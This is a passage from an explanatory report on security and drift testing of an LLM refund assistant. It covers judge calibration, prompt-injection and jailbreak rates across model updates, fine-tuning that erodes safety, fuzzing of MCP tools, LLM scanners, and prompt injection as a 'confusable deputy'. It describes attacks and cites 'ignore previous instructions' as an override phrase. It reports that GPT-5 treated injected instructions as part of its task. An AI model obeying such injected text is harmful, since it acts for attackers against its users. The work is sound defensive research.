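To calibrate a judge, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If v is the true violation rate, the judge flags

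f = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity).

As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the raw share of verdicts is therefore biased, but it can be corrected by solving for the true rate:

v = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. When the true violation rate is 2%, the judge flags 6.7% of replies, and most of those flags are false. When the true rate doubles to 4%, it flags 8.4%. The correction recovers both true rates, but detecting the doubling takes about 3,800 cases per version, compared with 1,140 for an error-free judge, even if the shop knows the judge's error rates exactly.

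The correction can also mislead if the judge's error rates differ on the new version. Suppose the update only makes replies longer, and the judge wrongly flags 7% of acceptable replies instead of 5%. It then flags 8.7% of all replies, and correcting with the old error rates gives a violation rate of 4.3%, although the true rate is still 2%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly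 put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. The shop should therefore have people label replies from both the old and the new version.

Judges also disagree with each other. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave 6,840 apparent jailbreaks to judges from five companies. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. Some replies began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content anyway, so a judge given only the opening would misclassify them as refusals.

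Asking several judges can help if they make different mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a committee of three models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.92 with the human graders. Asking one judge repeatedly is less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repetition adds little when the errors are correlated.

### When the judge itself is updated

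Newer judges aren't always stricter or more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in essay scoring. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of judge models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two gave different pass/fail verdicts on a third of the proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific criticisms of each one, so someone who read only its explanations might not have noticed the repeated score.

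These failures need different remedies:

| What happened to the new judge | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer separates good from bad | Most scores are identical | Don't use it |
| It ranks replies differently | The order changes more than it does when one judge scores twice | Rescore the old replies or keep the old judge |
| It is uniformly stricter or more lenient | Scores move but the order holds | Adjust the scores |

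Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on examples with known quality are enough to tell these apart. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two more pairs of judges, and the diagnosis held up. But they worked mainly with research proposals, and Mistral's scores didn't collapse when it reviewed code, so the shop would have to use its own replies as the examples.

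The shop should keep the judge fixed while it compares two versions of the assistant. For continuous monitoring, it needs the old, human-graded replies described earlier and must rescore them often enough to tell a change in the judge from a change in the product. In one of Li's simulations, only the judge changed. With 50 graded replies and a check every 20 steps, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 replies and a check every five steps, it made no such errors.

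### Better answers, weaker resistance

An update can improve an application's ordinary work and also make it easier to manipulate. Both can have the same cause, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow an attacker's more reliably. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a normal part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It finished the user's task in 94% of all attacked runs, including those in which the attack failed.

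Recent studies have found large changes in both directions:

| Change | What the study measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Successful injections (Nguyen and colleagues) | 17.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | Successful injections (Nguyen and colleagues) | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Successful jailbreaks (Franco) | 5.8% | 2.7% |
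| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Successful jailbreaks (Franco) | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The new Flash-Lite model also completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 67.5%. A company that tested only ordinary tasks would have adopted it. The rise in successful attacks may be smaller than it looks, because the older model wasn't tested on 20 attacks that tended to succeed more often than the rest. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, but GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better.

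Franco's results are especially relevant to semantic attacks because one of the two methods reframes a harmful request persuasively and sends it once. This worked on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The same update improved resistance in some areas. With the other method, which searches for a wording that works, the success rate of attacks on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

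Fable 5 did better partly because it answered only 56% of the attack prompts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, the search method succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, but persuasion still succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1. The shop should therefore measure how often the assistant refuses honest customers as well as how well it resists attacks, because an assistant can lower the attack success rate simply by refusing more prompts.

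Newer models resist jailbreaks better on average. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer releases. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak resistance, found the same trend. To check whether newer models did better only because they had seen the benchmark in training, it trained two older models directly on the benchmark. Attacks on those models still succeeded 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models. But the rate was as high as 63% for two recent models, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B, so a company updating a specific model can't rely on the average.

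### A hundred harmless examples

The shop might also fine-tune a model, training it further on the shop's own examples, perhaps to match the staff's tone. This can weaken safety training even if the examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. The attack success rate was 67.0% after further training on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and 67.9% with 5,000, so nearly all the damage came from the first hundred.

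In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. It also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. A company that fine-tunes a model twice on the same data should therefore test both resulting models, because they may not be equally safe.

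The content of the examples also mattered. When the researchers trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than after training on human answers. With one dataset, it was slightly safer than the original model after the first pass through the data. These tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so they could miss a refund assistant that still refuses such requests but has become more likely to believe false claims about couriers.

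### Running the attack suite again

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as relevant to security, particularly if the application has access to tools or private data. For the shop, this means that whenever it reruns the ordinary refund requests, it also reruns its injection tests and the tests containing false claims about couriers, approvals and receipts.

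A suite containing only attacks that once worked will make almost any update look like an improvement. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time can enter the suite after one success, then fail 70% of the time on reruns even if nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in different agent programs, and only 22% worked again. The new programs may explain much of the drop, but some of it would probably have occurred in the original programs too. The shop should keep failed attacks in the suite as well, and run everything several times on both versions.

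Old attacks can also miss new weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation. Someone who kept only the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.8 would have tested Fable 5.1 mostly where it was strong. The shop therefore needs both a fixed set of attacks for comparison and a fresh search for attacks on each new version, with the same effort and attacking model each time.

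Suppose the June version pays honest customers more reliably but accepts false claims about couriers twice as often. The shop could keep the old version for as long as the provider offers it, or adopt the new one and rely on the payment code to stop those claims by checking for proof of delivery. For lies that no record can expose, such as a faked photograph of a broken kettle, it could lower the amount the assistant may refund without staff approval, though this would give staff more work.

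## How far can traditional security testing tools be extended?

Much of the refund assistant is ordinary software, such as database queries, a login page, payment code and a program that assembles the prompt. Security testers have spent decades building tools for code like this. These tools work less well on the model because most of the assumptions behind them don't hold for it.

### What the tools assume

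NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, a March 2026 article by a penetration testing manager, lists four of these assumptions: that testers can define the right output for each input, that the software behaves the same way every time, that its logic is mostly in the source code, and that its security boundaries are explicit. Many tools also need a visible failure, such as a crash or an error message.

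| Assumption | The shop's payment code | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can define the right output | A $150 refund without staff approval must fail | Many different replies would be acceptable |
| Runs are repeatable | The same request gets the same result | The same request may get a different result |
| The logic is in the code | Anyone can read the line that sets the limit | Behaviour depends on weights, the prompt and fetched documents |
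| Boundaries are explicit | A call either has staff approval or doesn't | Any text in the prompt can influence the result |
| Failures are visible | A rejected payment returns an error | A wrong refund looks just like a right one |

The article describes a team that released a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation that wasn't in the test suite. The chatbot replied without crashing. NVISO doesn't identify the team, so the example is an illustration, not evidence of how common such failures are.

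Developers can make a model's output more repeatable by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero. This helps them reproduce a result, but the repeated answer can still be wrong.

The code around the model still needs conventional tests, because some apparent model errors start there. Ma and colleagues point out that a formatting error in this code can produce a bad prompt and so a bad answer. Suppose the shop's code writes a dispatch date as 03/06, meaning 3 June, and the model reads it as 6 March. The assistant then pays a refund far too early. A developer might spend days rewording the system prompt when a simple test of the date format would have found the fault.

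### Static analysis

Static analysis of the refund assistant could find a missing check on the $100 limit, a password left in the source code, or an order lookup that inserts the customer's text directly into a database query.

Developers have adapted traditional security testing to the tools that agents use. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a plain-English description and a list of arguments. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran several analysers on 273 open-source MCP servers.

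CodeQL, a general code analyser, flagged 95 of the servers. Cisco's MCP scanner searches tool descriptions for risky terms, has a model judge each description, and compares what the code does with its documentation. It flagged 46 servers. VIPER-MCP traces whether a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation, then has an agent try to trigger the problem. It flagged 48 servers and confirmed exploits on 11.

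These counts are hard to interpret. Many of CodeQL's alerts concerned general code hygiene, such as writing sensitive values to a log, rather than the tools' arguments. An unconfirmed alert can also be real. On one server, VIPER-MCP's agent tested a suspected flaw with a harmless public web address and did not confirm it, but Ananto and colleagues used hostile addresses to show that it existed.

Static analysis can't do much with rules written in English. It can check that the program loads the sentence about photographs into the system prompt, but not that the model will follow it. It would also miss the note on the policy page that led the assistant to waive the photograph requirement, because that note isn't in the source code.

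### Fuzzing

A modern fuzzer detects crashes and also keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program, since changing that input further may reach deeper parts. The fuzzer might find that the shop's order lookup crashes when the order number contains an emoji.

Neither signal helps much with the model. A wrongful refund doesn't crash anything, and nearly every request runs the same model code, whether it concerns a kettle or a gift card. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by meaning instead, for example by converting test prompts to embeddings and checking that they fall into many different clusters. This could show the shop that it has no tests about gift cards, but not whether the assistant answers questions about them correctly.

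Ananto and colleagues successfully extended fuzzing by giving it a better test oracle for an agent's tools. The description a model uses to choose a tool also implies what the tool shouldn't do. If a tool is described as reading files in a certain folder, opening a file elsewhere is a violation, even if the tool returns normally.

The ToFu system first collects each tool's description and arguments. A language model then picks suitable checks from a library of 74. They might test which folder the tool opens when given a file path, or which machine it contacts when given a web address. The model also writes starting inputs, which the fuzzer varies for 60 seconds per tool while keeping to the declared argument types.

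Ordinary code, never the model, determines whether a tool has failed. For tools written in Python, this code records the files the tool opens, the commands it runs and the connections it makes. For other tools, the code mostly checks whether they accepted an input they should have rejected.

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 of the 273 servers.

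| Type of bug | Verified bugs |
|---|---|
| Returning hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Opening files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting input forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Contacting addresses that the tool shouldn't | 7 |
| Leaking data | 5 |
| Running commands hidden in an input | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The 273 servers list 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in a typical full test. The 343 tools with bugs are a tenth of those listed and nearly a quarter of those that ran. The sample may also over-represent weak servers, because a server counted only if at least one of its tools returned successfully on a hostile input, which could have excluded servers that rejected every hostile input.

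Of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged, 110 were also flagged by at least one of five other methods, so ToFu's main advantage is showing which flaws are real. Those methods also flagged 88 servers that ToFu didn't. About 63% of these failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran. Unlike static analysis, which needs only the code, a runtime test needs a working environment with valid logins.

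The choice of checks matters too. Applying all 74 checks to every tool more than doubled the number of reports. For the tools that were flagged only in this setup, over 90% of the reports were false.

Fuzzing a tool that acts on the world can cause damage. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its own folder, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened. The shop should fuzz its refund tool only in a sealed test environment with no real money.

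### Can a fuzzer tell whether a refund was deserved?

ToFu's oracle works because a tool's arguments and effects usually contain enough information to recognise the violation. Let a be the arguments of a call and e its observed effects. The verdict is a function

O(a, e) = violation or no violation.

If a tool is allowed to open files in only one folder, opening a file elsewhere is a violation, whatever the user said beforehand.

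Suppose an honest customer and a liar each report that a $60 kettle never arrived. In both cases the assistant calls the refund tool with an order number, $60 and the original card, and the payment code issues the refund. Apart from the order number, a and e are identical, so the oracle has to give the same verdict on both refunds. Adding the courier's record r gives O(a, e, r), which can catch a claim that the record contradicts. But if the courier has no proof of delivery in either case, r is also the same, and no oracle that uses only a, e and r can tell the liar from the honest customer.

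The shop could still benefit from this kind of fuzzer. Suppose that, according to its description, the refund tool pays at most $100 without approval, and only to the original card. The fuzzer could try $5,000, a negative amount and a different card number. ToFu's library covers general software weaknesses, so someone would have to write these checks first, which ToFu's design allows.

ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it can miss faults that span several calls. For example, if the payment code refunds the same $60 kettle twice, each call looks fine on its own. Ananto and colleagues leave testing sequences of calls to future work.

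### Dynamic scanners

A conventional dynamic scanner can still test the shop's login page, the order number field and how the chat window displays replies. If the customer's browser runs web code from the assistant's reply, the scanner has found a serious flaw, and it doesn't matter that a model wrote the code.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the checks on tool calls by bypassing the model and sending calls straight to the component that enforces the rules. The shop's testers could send the payment code a $500 refund with no staff approval. If the code issues the refund, the approval rule exists only in the system prompt, and nothing else will stop an attacker who gets the model to ignore it.

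### Scanners built for language models

Newer scanners keep the design of a dynamic scanner but attack with prompts. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes them as collections of paired attackers and graders. The attacker supplies prompts from a fixed list or from a model that writes them during the test. The grader checks whether each attack succeeded, using text patterns or a model judge.

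| Scanner in 2024 | Main source of attacks | Main method of grading |
|---|---|---|
| garak, associated with Nvidia | Fixed prompts, many from published research | Matching words and patterns |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | A model, which can hold a conversation of several turns | A model judge |
| Giskard, from the company of that name | Fixed prompts and a model that reads a description of the application | Mostly a model judge |
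| CyberSecEval, from Meta | Tests of unsafe code, plus jailbreaks | Rules for recognising unsafe code |

Another scanner, Promptfoo, lets users choose the risks to test separately from the methods of attack. According to its documentation, "plugins" cover the risks, such as an agent misusing its tools, and "strategies" determine how the attacks are delivered, such as through a standard jailbreak or a request that escalates over several turns. A preset covers ten risks that OWASP lists for agents.

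Brokman and colleagues ran the four scanners in the table against four models with about 5,000 prompts, and people labelled more than a thousand of the replies. Garak had the widest range of attacks, but its error rate in detecting successful ones reached 37%. The scanners that used model judges graded more reliably, and PyRIT had the fewest errors.

Garak's grading was still a problem in 2026. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version in which 82% of the graders followed fixed rules. Garak's own grader and a general model judge both judged about 23,000 replies from three models. The disagreement rate D is the share of replies on which their verdicts differed.

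The graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than 50% in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed on 97%. In one example, the rule-based grader counted a refusal as a successful attack because it matched keywords and couldn't interpret the reply.

Graders can disagree even when they report the same attack success rate. Suppose there are 100 replies. One grader marks numbers 1 to 20 as successful attacks, and the other marks numbers 21 to 40. Both report 20%, but they disagree on 40 replies and have no successful attack in common. In general,

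|rate₁ − rate₂| ≤ D,

so a high D means that the rates could differ a lot, though they don't have to. A company that compares two scanners should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as totals.

Erez and colleagues used a third model to check both graders. Replacing garak's graders in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, and they found that reported success rates could rise or fall by up to 33% depending on the grader. The accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with the third model, although human labels supported its verdicts. Both studies came from Fujitsu's researchers and neither measured promptfoo, so there is still little independent evidence about missed and false findings.

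Even a perfect grader would have trouble judging an attack from the assistant's reply alone. The assistant may say that a refund is on its way when the payment code has rejected it, or decline a refund it has already paid. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to pair each attack with its own detection method, and notes that when an attack aims to trigger an action, checking for the action usually works better than scanning the output. The shop could use PyRIT to run the dishonest conversations, then grade them against the payment log and the courier's records.

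### Blocklists and the missing root fix

A blocklist rejects inputs that match known attacks. It works best where few inputs are legitimate, but in those cases the shop can do even better by listing the inputs it accepts. If order numbers always have eight digits, the order lookup can reject everything else. The chat window has to accept any message a customer might write, and as David C points out, there are infinitely many ways to rephrase "ignore previous instructions".

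In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, he mainly warns against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In an SQL injection, someone types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as an order number, and the database carries it out.

Parameterised queries remove the cause of SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as "find the order whose number is ?", and supplies the customer's text separately. The command is fixed before the text is added, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up. If the text contains a command to delete every order, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

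A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The system prompt and the customer's message become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give some text priority, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But he argues that they impose a distinction the technology doesn't have, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

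David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The refund assistant can request payments and the customer can't, so the customer tries to get the assistant to do it. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it causes. He suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

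Even a perfect separation of data from instructions would leave semantic attacks possible. A database that uses parameterised queries will still store a false address if a customer enters one. Similarly, "my kettle never arrived" contains no instruction, and an assistant that treated it purely as data would still have to assess whether it was true.

SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies that add language models to their products without planning for prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

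### Penetration tests

Penetration testing adapts better to semantic attacks than other traditional methods because a skilled tester can read the refund policy, invent a plausible story and change the story when the assistant refuses. The tester could also impersonate another customer by using an address the assistant leaked.

The OWASP AI Exchange proposes that a penetration test of an agent cover four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and any messages between agents. It recommends testing long conversations separately, since a model that resists a single malicious message may comply after ten. Testers should also try to wear down the people who approve actions. In the shop, they could submit dozens of refund requests above $100 and see whether staff start to approve them without reading them.

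Ordinary penetration tests often report whether an attack works. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting success rates instead, because an attack may work on a model only some of the time. If a false story succeeds in three of 20 attempts, the estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%.

This also changes what a retest can show. Suppose the true rate is 15%, the developers edit the system prompt, and the edit has no effect at all. The chance that five new attempts all fail is

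0.85⁵ ≈ 44%.

The tester would quite often declare the problem fixed when nothing had changed. The chance of this mistake falls below 5% only after 19 failed attempts in a row.

A penetration test is also expensive and covers only a few days. The shop can turn the findings into automated regression tests. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an early-stage project for doing this with known abuses of agents.

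### No weakness class for manipulation by content

Security teams often organise their work with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains. For example, SQL injection is CWE-89. Many analysers report their findings by CWE number, and most of ToFu's checks correspond to CWE entries.

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tried to match each risk in the 2025 OWASP Top 10 with CWE entries. Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, and shares features with several older ones. Excessive agency matches missing permission checks. The researchers found no direct equivalent for misinformation, which they connect with content manipulation and social engineering. They say this is because the risk comes from the way models generate text, while CWE describes flaws in how people build software.

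A team that plans its tests from the catalogue could therefore test for prompt injection but not for false or misleading content. The gap in the mapping doesn't exactly match semantic attacks, because Singh and colleagues describe deceptive text that a model produces, while the dishonest customer gives deceptive text to a model.

Some semantic attacks also depend on a weakness listed in CWE. If the shop pays because a customer says the courier's record is wrong, and no code checks the record, the flaw resembles CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity. The survey lists that entry under data poisoning. The lie about a kettle with no proof of delivery is harder to classify, because the shop has no authentic record to check and its software may contain no flaw.

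### Guidance on attacks and on drift

Two recent documents deal with both attacks and drift, but they are much more specific about attacks.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) lists drift and gradual degradation among the reasons AI systems fail, and argues that conventional security testing can't cover all of these reasons. Version 1 has 32 test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. They include tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, limits on what agents may do, hallucinations and people's over-reliance on AI. No test case has drift in its title. The closest is probably "robustness to new data", which concerns unfamiliar inputs more than change over time.

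The training company Practical DevSecOps suggests running the guide's injection tests before release and monitoring for drift afterwards. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly treats drift as part of validating a model's performance, separate from simulated attacks. An organisation that buys only a security test might therefore get no assessment of drift.

ETSI, a European standards body, published the technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, and it became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. ETSI (2025) described the specification as 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

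| Subject | What the standard says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | Required |
| Release | Test systems before deployment | Required |
| Choice of model | Rerun evaluations on a released model before using it | Required |
| Permissions | Grant only the permissions that the system needs | Required |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Required |
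| Prompts | Keep a log of changes to the system prompt | Recommended |
| Major updates | Repeat the security tests as if for a new version | Recommended |
| Drift | Watch for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | Recommended |

A company could meet ETSI's mandatory requirements by testing its application once and keeping logs that nobody reads. ETSI recommends analysing the logs to check that a model still produces the desired outputs, but it doesn't say how large a change is acceptable or how many tests are enough. It also doesn't define a "major" update. Few people would call a new sentence on the refund policy page major, even though it could change how the assistant handles every refund request for a broken product.

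The language on drift may be weaker because the methods are new. NIST (2026) argues that companies need to monitor AI systems after deployment, partly to track drift, but calls the best practices, validated methods and shared vocabulary for this "nascent".

### Would ordinary access checks prevent more harm?

A security engineer could reasonably object that the shop should spend less time testing the model and more time limiting what it can do. David C roughly agrees. He argues that because a model is inherently confusable, developers should focus more on fixed limits in ordinary code than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

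Some invented figures show why this is attractive. Suppose the shop gets 400 dishonest claims a month for $60 each. The courier's records contradict 300 of them, and there is no record for the other 100. The assistant pays 20% of the contradicted claims and 90% of those with no record.

| Measure | Loss on contradicted claims | Loss on claims without a record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $5,400 | $9,000 |
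| Testing that leads to half as many wrong payments on contradicted claims | $1,800 | $5,400 | $7,200 |
| Payment code that checks for proof of delivery | $0 | $5,400 | $5,400 |

The check saves twice as much as the testing and may take only a few lines of code. Drift in the model doesn't weaken it, because its results change only if someone edits the check or the records change.

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can request a refund but can't approve one, so the assistant shouldn't be able to approve one either. It could collect the details and submit the request, and the payment code or a member of staff would decide whether to approve it. A customer who deceived the assistant would then gain little more than they could by lying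 on a web form.

ToFu's results partly support this view, since many of the flaws it found came from tools that didn't validate their inputs, an old problem with established remedies. The results also show that developers often leave out input validation, so companies still have to test that it exists and works.

Access checks don't help a customer whom the assistant wrongly turns away. If the assistant miscounts the fourteen days and never submits the request, the payment code never runs. Access checks also can't replace judgement, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a broken kettle. If the shop leaves that decision to the model, it has to test how well the model decides, and test again when the model changes.
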